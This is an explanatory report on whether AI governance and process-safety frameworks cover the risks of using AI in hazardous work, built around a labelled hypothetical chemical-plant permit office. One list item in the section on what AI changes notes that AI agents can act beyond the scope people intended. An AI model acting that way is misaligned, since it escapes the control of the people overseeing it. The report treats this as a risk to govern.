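# Do existing safety frameworks cover what AI changes in safety-critical work?

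## Safety-critical work, safety frameworks and what AI changes

A safety-critical workflow is a sequence of work steps in which an undetected error can lead to death, injury or major damage. Examples include preparing a chemotherapy dose, handing a stretch of railway track to a repair gang, and opening a pipe at a chemical plant that recently held acid. Organisations that do such work have had safety rules for decades. More recently, governments and standards bodies have written rules for artificial intelligence, and an organisation that uses an AI tool in hazardous work may now have to comply with both sets. Even together, the two sets may not cover what the tool changes.

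Firms already use such tools. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The most common specific use, at 25.1% of the total, was generating safety documents such as risk assessments and method statements. One respondent used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write safety documents and claimed an accuracy above 90%. The firm had managers check the documents, kept the tool away from high-risk operations, and planned to extend its AI to inspections and permits within three years. The survey ran from August to November 2024, mostly through LinkedIn, and models have advanced considerably since, so it is a poor guide to how common each use is today, though still a fair guide to the kinds of work people give to AI.

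### Basic terms

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as solvent under pressure in a pipe. A safeguard is any technical or human measure that stops an error from causing harm, such as a relief valve that vents a vessel or a technician checking that a pipe is empty before loosening the bolts.

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), a paper from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, distinguishes three ways AI can enter this scheme. An AI system can itself be a safeguard, for instance when it shuts down equipment. It can monitor other technical safeguards and flag one that seems unsound. Or it can support a person whose task is a safeguard, for instance by diagnosing the state of a plant for an operator facing many alarms at once. An AI that drafts documents also supports people in this way, but its effect on safety is easy to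 overlook because introducing it changes no equipment.

A safety management system is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling them, checking the controls and learning from failures. The *Safety Management Manual* of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines it as including organisational structures and accountability as well as policies and procedures. An airline uses such a system when it collects crew reports of near misses, spots a pattern and changes a checklist.

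Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing the right thing when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard in this field, IEC 61508. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. IEC also lists decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety among the systems to which the standard can apply. The overview reproduces the findings of a small British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which long predates the use of AI to write specifications. The most common primary cause was a mistake in specifying what the system should do, at 44%, while changes after commissioning accounted for another 20%.

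A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines the argument as applying to "a given application in a given operating environment". A railway that has made the safety case for a new signalling system on one line therefore cannot simply reuse that case for another line with different trains and gradients.

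### Two families of framework

IEC 61508 and the aviation manual belong to a family of frameworks for hazardous work. These frameworks start with the accidents that could happen, such as explosions, collisions or poisonings, and the safeguards against them. The other family is AI governance frameworks, which are laws, standards and guidelines on managing the risks of AI. Three recur in the literature: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is a voluntary guideline; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI; and the EU AI Act, which is a law. Because they have to apply to recruitment software as well as power grids, physical safety is one of many concerns they cover, alongside privacy, discrimination and transparency.

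Risk has a slightly different meaning in the two families. Ringstad and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act ties risk to threats against societal and human values, which fits badly with how an oil company thinks about fires and explosions, although the Act counts some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. They also criticize current approaches to AI, which tend to test the model apart from the routines it will be used in and then rely on human oversight as the final safeguard without establishing that people can provide it.

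Others have tried to say more exactly where the join fails. In road transport, according to *UGAF-ITS* (2026), the engineering standards for vehicle safety and cybersecurity offer rigorous methods, but none of them connects to ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) makes a blunter point about the NIST framework: since it deliberately sets no thresholds or decision rules, an organisation can comply in full and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) finds that neither NIST nor ISO/IEC 42001 links the degree of automation to the expected harm. The missing quantity, in that paper's notation, is

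P(H | F, A)

that is, the probability of harm H, given that a failure F has occurred and that the work runs at automation level A. All three papers go on to propose frameworks of their own, which gives their authors a motive to find the existing ones wanting. Still, the last of these omissions is a serious one for hazardous work, and a small example shows why.

### An invented permit office

In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, an office issues maintenance permits at a chemical plant. Each permit specifies which piece of equipment the fitters may open and which valves they must lock shut first, so that nothing flows into the pipe while they work. The office used to issue 60 permits a day. After it brought in an AI assistant that reads the plant drawings and drafts the plans showing which valves to lock, it issued 90.

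| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permits a day | 60 | 90 |
| Jobs for which the plant drawing is wrong | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Drawing errors the permit writer catches by walking the pipework | 9 in 10 | The draft no longer depends on a walk |
| Remaining errors the reviewer misses | 1 in 10 | Nobody has measured this |
| Reviewers | 2, with 7 working hours a day each | The same |
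| Review time needed for each permit | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The old arrangement worked well. The office handled 60 permits a day, and 1 job in 200 had a wrong drawing, so it met 0.3 drawing errors a day. The writers caught nine in ten of these on their walk, which left 0.03 a day. The reviewers then caught nine in ten of the rest, which left 0.003. So a permit with the wrong valves reached the fitters about once in 333 working days, and even then a fitter might notice pressure in the line before anyone was harmed. The two reviewers also had enough time, since 60 permits took 600 of their combined 840 minutes a day.

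Now suppose that the plant takes both families of framework seriously. Its AI team checks that the assistant reads the drawings accurately, secures the data and names the two reviewers as the human oversight. Its safety team confirms that every permit still has a writer, a reviewer and a signature. Both teams approve the tool without asking what the walk was for. The writers walked the pipework to gather what they needed for the plan, and the procedure may never have listed the walk as a safeguard, yet it stopped nine drawing errors out of ten. The assistant may copy the drawings faithfully, and they are wrong as often as before, so F in the notation above is unchanged. But A has changed, and with it the chance that a wrong drawing ends with somebody opening a live pipe.

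A thorough assessment of the change would have caught this. Much of the disagreement about frameworks is about whether organisations will do such an assessment for a tool that only writes documents, and whether they would know what to look for.

### What AI changes

The lost walk is one instance of a wider set of changes, which can occur separately or together:

- An AI tool repeats an unexamined assumption, meaning something the work relies on being true that nobody has written down or checks, as fast as it can draft.
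- It can narrow a hazard analysis, the structured search for what could go wrong, because people who begin from its list may not look far beyond it.
- Review grows weak where people show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to mention.
- People lose skill when the tool takes over the practice that built it.
- The tool can change without anyone announcing it, through a supplier's update or through drift, a gradual loss of fit between an AI system and the conditions it works in.
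- An AI agent, which takes actions through software tools and does not only produce text or advice, can act beyond the scope that people intended for it.

The evidence for these is uneven. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of narrowed analysis, with formulas for how much an analyst's search may suffer, but not measurements of the effect. Respondents to the survey by Chambers and colleagues named over-reliance and the decline of safety-critical expertise as risks, which shows what practitioners worry about but not how often it happens. Security agencies share some of these concerns. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical plant.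 On the guidance page, the two lead agencies give drifting process models and bypasses of safety processes as examples of significant risks.

### Three answers

Some people think the existing safety frameworks are enough if organisations apply them properly. Others think the frameworks will be enough once they are extended, and a third group thinks safety-critical work involving AI needs a different kind of control.

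Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) comes closest to the view that existing frameworks are enough if properly applied. It says most of the law it enforces sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so the law applies "regardless of the technology being used". An employer whose AI affects health and safety must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE hopes people will eventually manage AI risk like any other. On this view, the permit office's problem is a bad risk assessment rather than a gap in the framework. The position is less settled than this suggests, because HSE also plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI, and research in 2026/27 on cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving one's thinking to a tool, in major-hazard industries.

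Ringstad and colleagues would partly apply the old methods and partly extend them. They would include AI applications in the analysis of safeguards that an oil company already performs. But they accept that the performance of software that learns and adapts will not stay fixed, so they want qualification to continue throughout its life. They admit that the practical tools for this do not exist yet.

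The argument for extending existing safety frameworks starts with the lack of detail in AI guidance. In 2024 CDC, the US public health agency, observed that many AI guidelines are general and lack methods suited to particular industries, and that very little guidance explains how to evaluate the risks of a workplace AI system. It proposes a remedy based on methods that safety practitioners already know, including the safety case. Car makers have gone further. *UGAF-ITS* notes that ISO/PAS 8800 extends established safety practice to vehicle functions that use AI. For the permit office, an extension might be a rule that someone must check any plan drafted from a drawing against the actual pipework.

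Proposals for a different kind of control vary. Siddique would qualify the whole workflow rather than the tool alone, because the same tool can improve or spoil an analysis depending on who looks first and at what. At the permit office, that would mean judging the writer, the assistant and the reviewer together. For AI agents, *AGENTSAFE* (2025) calls for controls that operate while the agent is running, because existing frameworks were not designed for the ways agents combine tools.

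Another proposal is to choose a different kind of AI. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering safety charity. Their paper, *The AI Safety Paradox*, concludes that general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is likely to outpace current assurance methods. A companion paper, *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), suggests looking into narrower systems that may be easier to assure. The researchers' objections to existing frameworks mostly concern supply chains, labour and the environment. These objections may be valid, but they do not show that a missing walk would go undetected under a chemical plant's own safety rules.

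## What AI governance frameworks require of the organisation using the AI

The permit office's AI team checked that the assistant reads drawings accurately, secured the data and named two reviewers to provide human oversight. Whether that was enough depends on what each framework requires of an organisation that buys and uses an AI system. Much of the text in these frameworks concerns the company that builds the system. The EU AI Act calls that company the provider and the organisation using the system the deployer, and these terms are useful for the other frameworks too.

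*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the three main instruments and argues that they cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should govern AI, the NIST framework covers how it should manage AI risk, and the EU AI Act covers what it must do by law. An organisation can therefore handle one of these well and have nothing in place for the others.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

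NIST released its framework in January 2023. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve by whatever means it chooses.

Govern covers standing arrangements such as policies, roles and an inventory of AI systems. Under Map, the organisation describes one system's purpose, users and setting to identify what might go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those risks and tracks them, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them, including whether to use the system at all. The permit office would put a named manager in charge of the assistant (Govern), describe how permits get written (Map), measure the error rate of the drafts (Measure) and decide what happens if that rate rises (Manage).

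Much of this work happens before anyone uses the system, but some outcomes apply to daily operations. Under the map function, the organisation should define how people will oversee the system and how proficient its operators must be. The measure function includes monitoring the system in production and showing that it can "fail safely", particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. The manage function includes a way to switch the system off, and a monitoring plan that covers overrides, incident response and change management. A chemical plant could choose to include much of its ordinary safety practice in that plan.

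In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. According to Dhiman, the document lists twelve risk areas and suggests more than 200 actions. One area is the arrangement between people and the AI, where NIST mentions automation bias and over-reliance.

The framework is voluntary, but Dhiman reports that it is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised it as a basis for a legal defence. For most users, the pressure to follow it comes from a customer, an insurer or a board.

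The framework assumes that an organisation knows its own work well enough to map it. A team that maps the permit office from its written procedure will miss the walk if the procedure does not mention it. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* criticises this gap.

### NIST's plan for critical infrastructure

NIST has recognised that operators of power grids and water systems need something more specific than its general AI framework. In April 2026, the two-page concept note *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile, which will adapt the general framework to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to address "the need for deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation".

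Apart from explainability, these are engineering terms. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A system degrades gracefully if it loses functions step by step under bad conditions rather than all at once. Fail-safe operation means that a failure leaves the equipment in a harmless state, as when a valve springs shut after losing power. Sheh and Stanley's examples include plant monitoring that detects when conditions have moved outside the system's verified range, and optimisation software that alerts human supervisors as it degrades.

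These properties suit AI that controls or monitors equipment, but they would help less in the permit office. A deterministic assistant would copy the same wrong drawing every time, and designing it to fail safely would not help, because it is working as designed when it copies the drawing. The concept note also invites comments on governance problems unique to critical infrastructure and on existing guidance that needs reinterpreting before it can apply there. An operator who has found a lost safeguard of this kind therefore has a reason to submit it.

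The profile is still only planned. NIST has opened a mailing list and what it calls a community of interest, and its *Concept Note* page describes the profile as guidance for operators, developers and vendors. The web page for the base framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". By early December 2026 there was no sign of a published draft of the profile or the revised framework. An organisation deciding about a tool now has the 2023 framework, its 2024 companion and NIST's stated intentions.

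### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to control its AI, much as it uses a safety management system to control hazards. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company that already holds those certificates will find the cycle of planning, doing, checking the results and correcting familiar.

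According to Dhiman, the standard's main requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. Clause 6.1 requires a risk assessment, and the standard adds an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. Clause 9 covers checking performance, and Clause 10 covers improvement. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and the organisation records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it has adopted and why it has left out the rest. Another annex lists sources of AI risk, including drift. Organisations that only use AI can also apply the standard, since it includes the AI customer as a role and some of its controls cover responsible use and keeping to a system's intended purpose.

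An accredited body can certify the result, usually for three years with a surveillance audit each year. The certificate shows that the organisation's management system conforms to the standard, within a scope the organisation itself has defined, but not that any particular AI system is accurate, safe or lawful. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the EU AI Act. A supplier's certificate is even weaker evidence for a buyer, because it covers how the supplier runs its own affairs and not what happens at the buyer's plant.

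In a certified system at the permit office, the plant's risk assessment might list "assistant misreads drawing" as a risk and "reviewer checks plan against drawing" as the control. Every permit would have a reviewer's signature, so an auditor who sampled fifty would find that they all conformed. But a plan based on a wrong drawing would still pass, because the reviewer would be checking it against the same drawing. A careful auditor might ask how anyone knows the drawings are right, but certification does not require that question.

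The standard assumes that a sound process will find the risks that matter and that the organisation will learn from what goes wrong. Learning from errors works well when they are frequent and do little harm, but in hazardous work the error an organisation learns from may also kill someone. With 90 permits a day and 1 wrong drawing in 200, the office receives an average of 0.45 wrong drawings a day. If reviewers still miss only one in ten, which is a generous assumption, 0.045 a day get through. Over the 250 working days between annual audits, that is about 11 permits with the wrong valves.

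### Which systems the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its heavier duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class in two ways. It may be a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I). Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

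Chemical plants are not on that list, so a tool that drafts permits there is probably outside the high-risk class. The same tool at a gas supplier might be high-risk if it counted as a safety component. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that being used in a listed sector is not enough to make a tool high-risk. An organisation looking to the Act for ways to control a hazardous use of AI would first need to check whether that use is in the high-risk class.

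The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and the recitals leave it to the provider to determine that purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, efficiency or automation does not count. However, a system counts regardless of its intended purpose if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety.

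It is unclear how a permit assistant would be classified under this test, even at the gas supplier. Its maker would very likely sell it as an efficiency tool. The backstop might then cover it, since a misread drawing could kill a fitter. But the Act's test concerns what happens when the AI fails. In the case of the lost walk, nothing malfunctions, and the harm comes from what people stopped doing once the AI was introduced.

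### What the Act requires of providers and deployers

For high-risk systems, the provider owes most of the duties. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI's life, covering its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. This applies only to risks that the provider can reduce through design or technical information. A provider could warn customers to check drawings against the actual pipework, but it could hardly know that one customer's permit writers had been doing so informally for years.

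Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The article also explicitly covers automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. Many safety standards offer less on this subject, but awareness is a modest goal. Warned reviewers may or may not find more errors, and the Act does not require the deployer to measure whether they do.

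The user's own duties are in Article 26. A deployer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need;
- make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose;
- monitor the system in operation, and suspend its use if it may present a risk to health or safety;
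- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents.

Read generously, two of these requirements could cover the loss of the walk. The plant's drawings are input data, and a drawing of pipework that no longer exists is arguably not relevant. A reviewer who cannot leave the office to look at a pipe also arguably lacks the necessary support. Neither reading is certain. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for oversight, so the plant still decides how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each permit.

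Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs after it is sold. Deployers may supply some of this data. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner after a death. Serious incidents include those the AI led to indirectly, so a fitter's injury would qualify if someone traced it back to the assistant. But an investigator who finds a wrong drawing and a signed permit may not look further. The discussion of changes to the AI covers how well such reporting works in practice.

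Article 4 sets a separate and much lighter duty that covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy, meaning their understanding of the AI they work with. The Omnibus softened this duty. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to drop it for companies altogether, but the legislators kept a reduced version. Organisations must take measures, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. Article 26 still sets a stricter rule on the competence of overseers, but only for high-risk systems. For a chemical plant's permit office, the Act's main operational demand today may therefore be some staff training.

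### The postponed dates

Articles 9, 14 and 26 were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days before that and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A hospital that buys a system to sort scans by urgency, as in Dhiman's example, would generally face the 2028 date because the system is a medical device. Legislators cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. However, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so companies should not plan on another extension.

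The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, so on the face of the text they have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it is unclear what the articles require of a provider before December 2027. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which suggests the legislators did not expect much monitoring before then.

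A less noticed provision may matter more to organisations buying AI now. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the date its rules apply to that system, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, this applies by type and model: once one unit is lawfully on the market, later units of the same model can follow without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An electricity company that installs a safety-related AI system in 2026 could therefore run it for years without coming under Article 26. If the supplier revises its model every few months, whether the system stays outside Article 26 depends on what counts as a significant change.

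In some hazardous industries, sector laws will set the requirements for AI in place of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Omnibus removed machinery from those rules, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery legislation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council list what those requirements must reflect, including risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list omits Article 26, so the Commission is not obliged to carry over the deployer's duties. Sector laws for aircraft and trains are likewise to adopt the design requirements of Articles 8 to 15 in due course. Any duties that airlines and railways have as users of AI will come from their own safety rules rather than the AI Act.

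Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus was mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. This is compatible with the criticism that the Act demands too little of organisations using AI, because a law can require extensive documentation from the makers of AI and still provide little guidance on how a chemical plant should review a permit.

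### Comparing the three

Because the three instruments overlap, consultants and researchers have produced many tables that match clauses of one to articles of another. Dhiman finds that all three treat governance as continuous, centre on risk management, and require documentation and human oversight. The earlier paper *UGAF-ITS* merged them into twelve shared controls for transport. An organisation can reasonably keep one inventory of its AI systems and one set of records for all three.

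The frameworks do not match in how they determine risk. Under the EU AI Act, a system's class depends mainly on whether its intended purpose is on a list. Under NIST's framework, people assess the risk in context, and under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation assesses the risk and keeps reducing it. The results can differ. Dhiman describes a system that is high-risk in law although a measurement in context finds little residual risk, and advises recording each result separately so that a favourable one does not obscure the others. The permit assistant is the reverse case, because the law probably imposes no special requirements on it, but a careful assessment of the plant would rank it among the more dangerous things in the building. Dhiman's scheme is conceptual and built around cloud computing companies, and nobody has yet tested it in the field.

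Mavračić (2025) argues in *Policy Cards* that all three instruments set out what an organisation must document, but not how to express it in a form that software can check while an AI agent is running. He proposes a machine-readable file of permitted and forbidden actions. This would help with rules that someone has already thought to write, but it would not have produced the rule about walking the pipework.

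All three also rely on human oversight and assume that the person assigned to oversee an AI system can do so. The Act comes closest to questioning this, because it requires overseers to have competence and support, but it treats these as things the deployer provides in advance, not as outcomes to test. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study of AI in American critical infrastructure, forecasts that AI will gradually displace human labour and leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time. If so, the assumption may become harder to defend, because oversight duties written for a well-staffed control room will be less effective when few staff remain.

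Another common assumption is that one can judge risk largely system by system, but this can miss errors that affect two systems at once. Suppose the plant buys a second AI tool to check the assistant's plans, and it catches nine in ten errors in a test with random errors. Drawings are wrong for 1 job in 200, so if the checker misses one error in ten, only 1 job in 2,000 should reach the reviewers with a wrong plan. But if the checker reads the same drawings as the assistant, it finds no discrepancy when a drawing is wrong, and the true figure is still 1 in 200. Each tool could pass its own assessment, yet multiplying the two results as if they were independent understates the risk tenfold.

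*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 7 December 2026, explains how to combine risks recorded for separate systems into one view for senior management. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) includes operational technology and "super intelligence" in its scope. But the guidance is meant to help executives compare risks in financial, mission and reputational terms and divide resources between them. Combining two tools' entries in a risk register does not reveal that both tools depend on the same drawing, so someone has to trace the work from the pipe to the permit to find that out.

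The table sets out what each instrument requires in operation and what it leaves to the organisation.

| Instrument | Operational duty | Legal force | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Define oversight, monitor the system in use, be able to switch it off, plan for incidents and changes | Voluntary, unless a contract or customer requires it | How much risk to accept, and finding out what the old way of working protected against |
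| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system for AI, with risk assessment, performance checks and correction | Voluntary, with optional certification | The scope, and whether a particular system is safe enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers support staff's AI literacy | Binding now, for all AI systems | How much literacy the work needs |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The provider manages the system's risks throughout its life | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Risks that arise from the user's own workflow |
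| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | Same dates as Article 9 | Finding out whether the overseers catch errors |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer follows instructions, assigns competent overseers, monitors, keeps logs, suspends use and reports | Same dates as Article 9; not on the list of rules to carry over for machinery | The number of reviewers, their time, and whether the drawings match the plant |
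| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on performance after sale | Binding for high-risk systems; not postponed by name, but of unclear effect before December 2027 | Noticing problems that the provider's data does not show |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | As for Article 72 | Recognising that the AI played a part in an accident |

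## What safety management and functional safety standards require

Safety frameworks for hazardous work start from possible accidents, so they should be more likely than the AI rules to reveal the loss of a safeguard. Whether they do depends on what an organisation must record and whether a tool that only drafts documents counts as a change.

### Process safety management in the United States

The American rule for plants that handle dangerous chemicals is a complete example of the method. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (Code of Federal Regulations, 29 CFR 1910.119) is meant to prevent or limit catastrophic releases, which are major uncontrolled emissions, fires or explosions that seriously endanger employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it. It applies to any process with a listed chemical at or above a threshold quantity, and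 to most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of a flammable gas or liquid in one place. Suppose the permit office belongs to an American plant covered by this rule.

The employer first compiles written information about the hazards of the chemicals, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the equipment. This includes the piping and instrument diagrams, which show each pipe, valve and sensor and are the drawings the AI assistant reads. When a managed change makes this information out of date, the employer has to update it. This existing duty to correct drawings depends on someone declaring the change. If a contractor rerouted a pipe years ago and told nobody, nothing prompts anyone to correct the drawing.

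A team then analyses the hazards. The rule accepts several methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, flow were higher or lower than intended, or reversed. In a fault tree analysis, the team starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. At least one team member must have experience of the particular process, and one must know the method. The analysis must cover engineering controls such as relief valves, administrative controls such as permits, the consequences if either kind fails, and human factors. A team must update it at least every five years.

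A competent team would ask what happens if a permit lists the wrong valves. It might well answer that a writer and a reviewer both check. That answer would have been sound before the AI arrived, but five years is a long time to rely on it afterwards. At 90 permits a day and 250 working days a year, the office issues 112,500 permits in that time. About 560 of those are for equipment with a wrong drawing. If the reviewers still miss one in ten, about 56 permits reach the fitters with the wrong valves before the rule requires anyone to update the analysis.

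The rule also requires written operating procedures, from startup to emergency shutdown, and safe work practices for certain dangerous jobs. These jobs include opening process equipment or piping, so the rule covers the office's work. The employer must review the operating procedures as often as necessary to keep them in line with practice, and certify every year that they are current and accurate. On a strict reading, this certification covers operating procedures but not safe work practices. Even so, a conscientious certifier might have noticed, long before the AI, that the writers walked the pipework, a step no document mentioned.

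Employers must consult employees on the hazard analysis and the other elements of process safety management, a less prominent duty that may be more useful here. Any of the permit writers could have mentioned the walk if somebody had asked how they prepared a plan.

Training is based on the written procedures. Employees who operate a process need initial training and a refresher at least every three years, and the employer must record how it verified that they understood the training. Maintenance employees need training in the procedures for their own tasks, but the rule sets no refresher interval for them. Permit writers and reviewers may belong to neither group. Even if the plant trains them as operators, their refresher will leave out the walk if the written procedure does.

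### When a new tool counts as a change

Management of change is the procedure an organisation uses to assess a change to equipment, software or method before it takes effect. The American rule requires it for changes to "process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures". Before the change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the procedures it alters, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the employees whose jobs it affects. The duty does not apply to a replacement in kind, one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump of the same type and rating.

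The rule appears to have required the plant to assess the AI assistant's effect on safety before anyone used it. The list of changes it covers includes changes in the "procedures or practices" that the rule requires. Safe ways of opening pipes are among those practices, and a new way of deciding which valves to lock changes how the plant opens pipes. A plant manager could argue that the assistant is office software and falls outside the list. The text gives that argument some support, because the rule describes process technology in terms of things like chemistry, flow diagrams and safe limits, but the broader reading looks stronger.

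This would not guarantee a good assessment. The rule requires the employer to consider the effect on safety, but not to have anyone watch how people do the work first, and someone who compares only the written procedures will find nothing missing. The definition of a replacement in kind raises a separate problem when a supplier swaps one version of a model for another. That problem belongs with the discussion of changes to the AI.

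If the assessment misses the walk, the next chance to find it is an incident investigation. The employer must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one. The employer must start within 48 hours and report the contributing factors. A splash of acid that burns one fitter may not be a catastrophic release, although other rules cover the injury. A fitter who notices pressure in a line and stops work has had a near miss, but the duty to investigate applies only if the release could have been catastrophic. Many of the 56 permits might therefore lead to no investigation.

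### Aviation's continuous version

Aviation standards have similar requirements, but with less detail and more emphasis on continuous monitoring. Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which ICAO sets aviation standards, requires states to make airlines, maintenance organisations and other providers have a safety management system. The system has four components: safety policy and objectives, risk management, safety assurance, and safety promotion, which includes training.

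Its provision on change is broader than the American chemical rule. It requires a provider to have a process for identifying changes that may affect the level of safety risk, without listing which kinds of change count. If an airline's maintenance planners began using AI to draft the task cards that mechanics follow, it would be hard to argue that the provision did not apply.

Safety assurance also requires the provider to monitor its safety performance against its own indicators, which the chemical rule does not. The airline might count the errors that mechanics report in task cards. But this count can mislead if the AI also changes how mechanics check the cards. Mechanics who trust the cards more and question them less will report fewer errors, even if the cards have not improved.

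### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is narrower than safety management. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable a control or protection system must be. Engineers use the hazard analysis to determine how much risk the safety function must remove, and the more it must remove, the higher the level. For a function expected to be needed no more than once a year, the level limits the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that operates more often or continuously, the level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

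| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A valve that must open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high is in the SIL 2 band if it fails on 1 demand in 200. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years, the vessel goes unprotected about once in 2,000 years. By comparison, the permit writers' walk missed 1 wrong drawing in 10, just outside the weakest band. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the standard's third edition, keeps the bottom of the SIL 4 band as the lowest failure target for any single system.

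### Random and systematic failure

These numbers make most sense for random hardware failures, which occur when a part wears out or breaks unpredictably. A manufacturer can estimate their rate by watching many identical parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, defines a systematic failure as one tied deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by modifying, for instance, the design, the operational procedures or the documentation. Software failures are systematic because software does not wear out, and a program with a bug will fail every time the same conditions occur.

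The permit office's problem also fits this definition rather well. A wrong drawing leads to a wrong plan each time a job involves that pipe, and the remedy is to correct a document.

IEC concedes in the draft that there is generally no way to quantify the probability of systematic failures. The standard therefore prescribes methods for specifying, designing, testing and reviewing a system, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Developers who meet all the requirements may claim the target failure rate for the safety function without measuring it directly.

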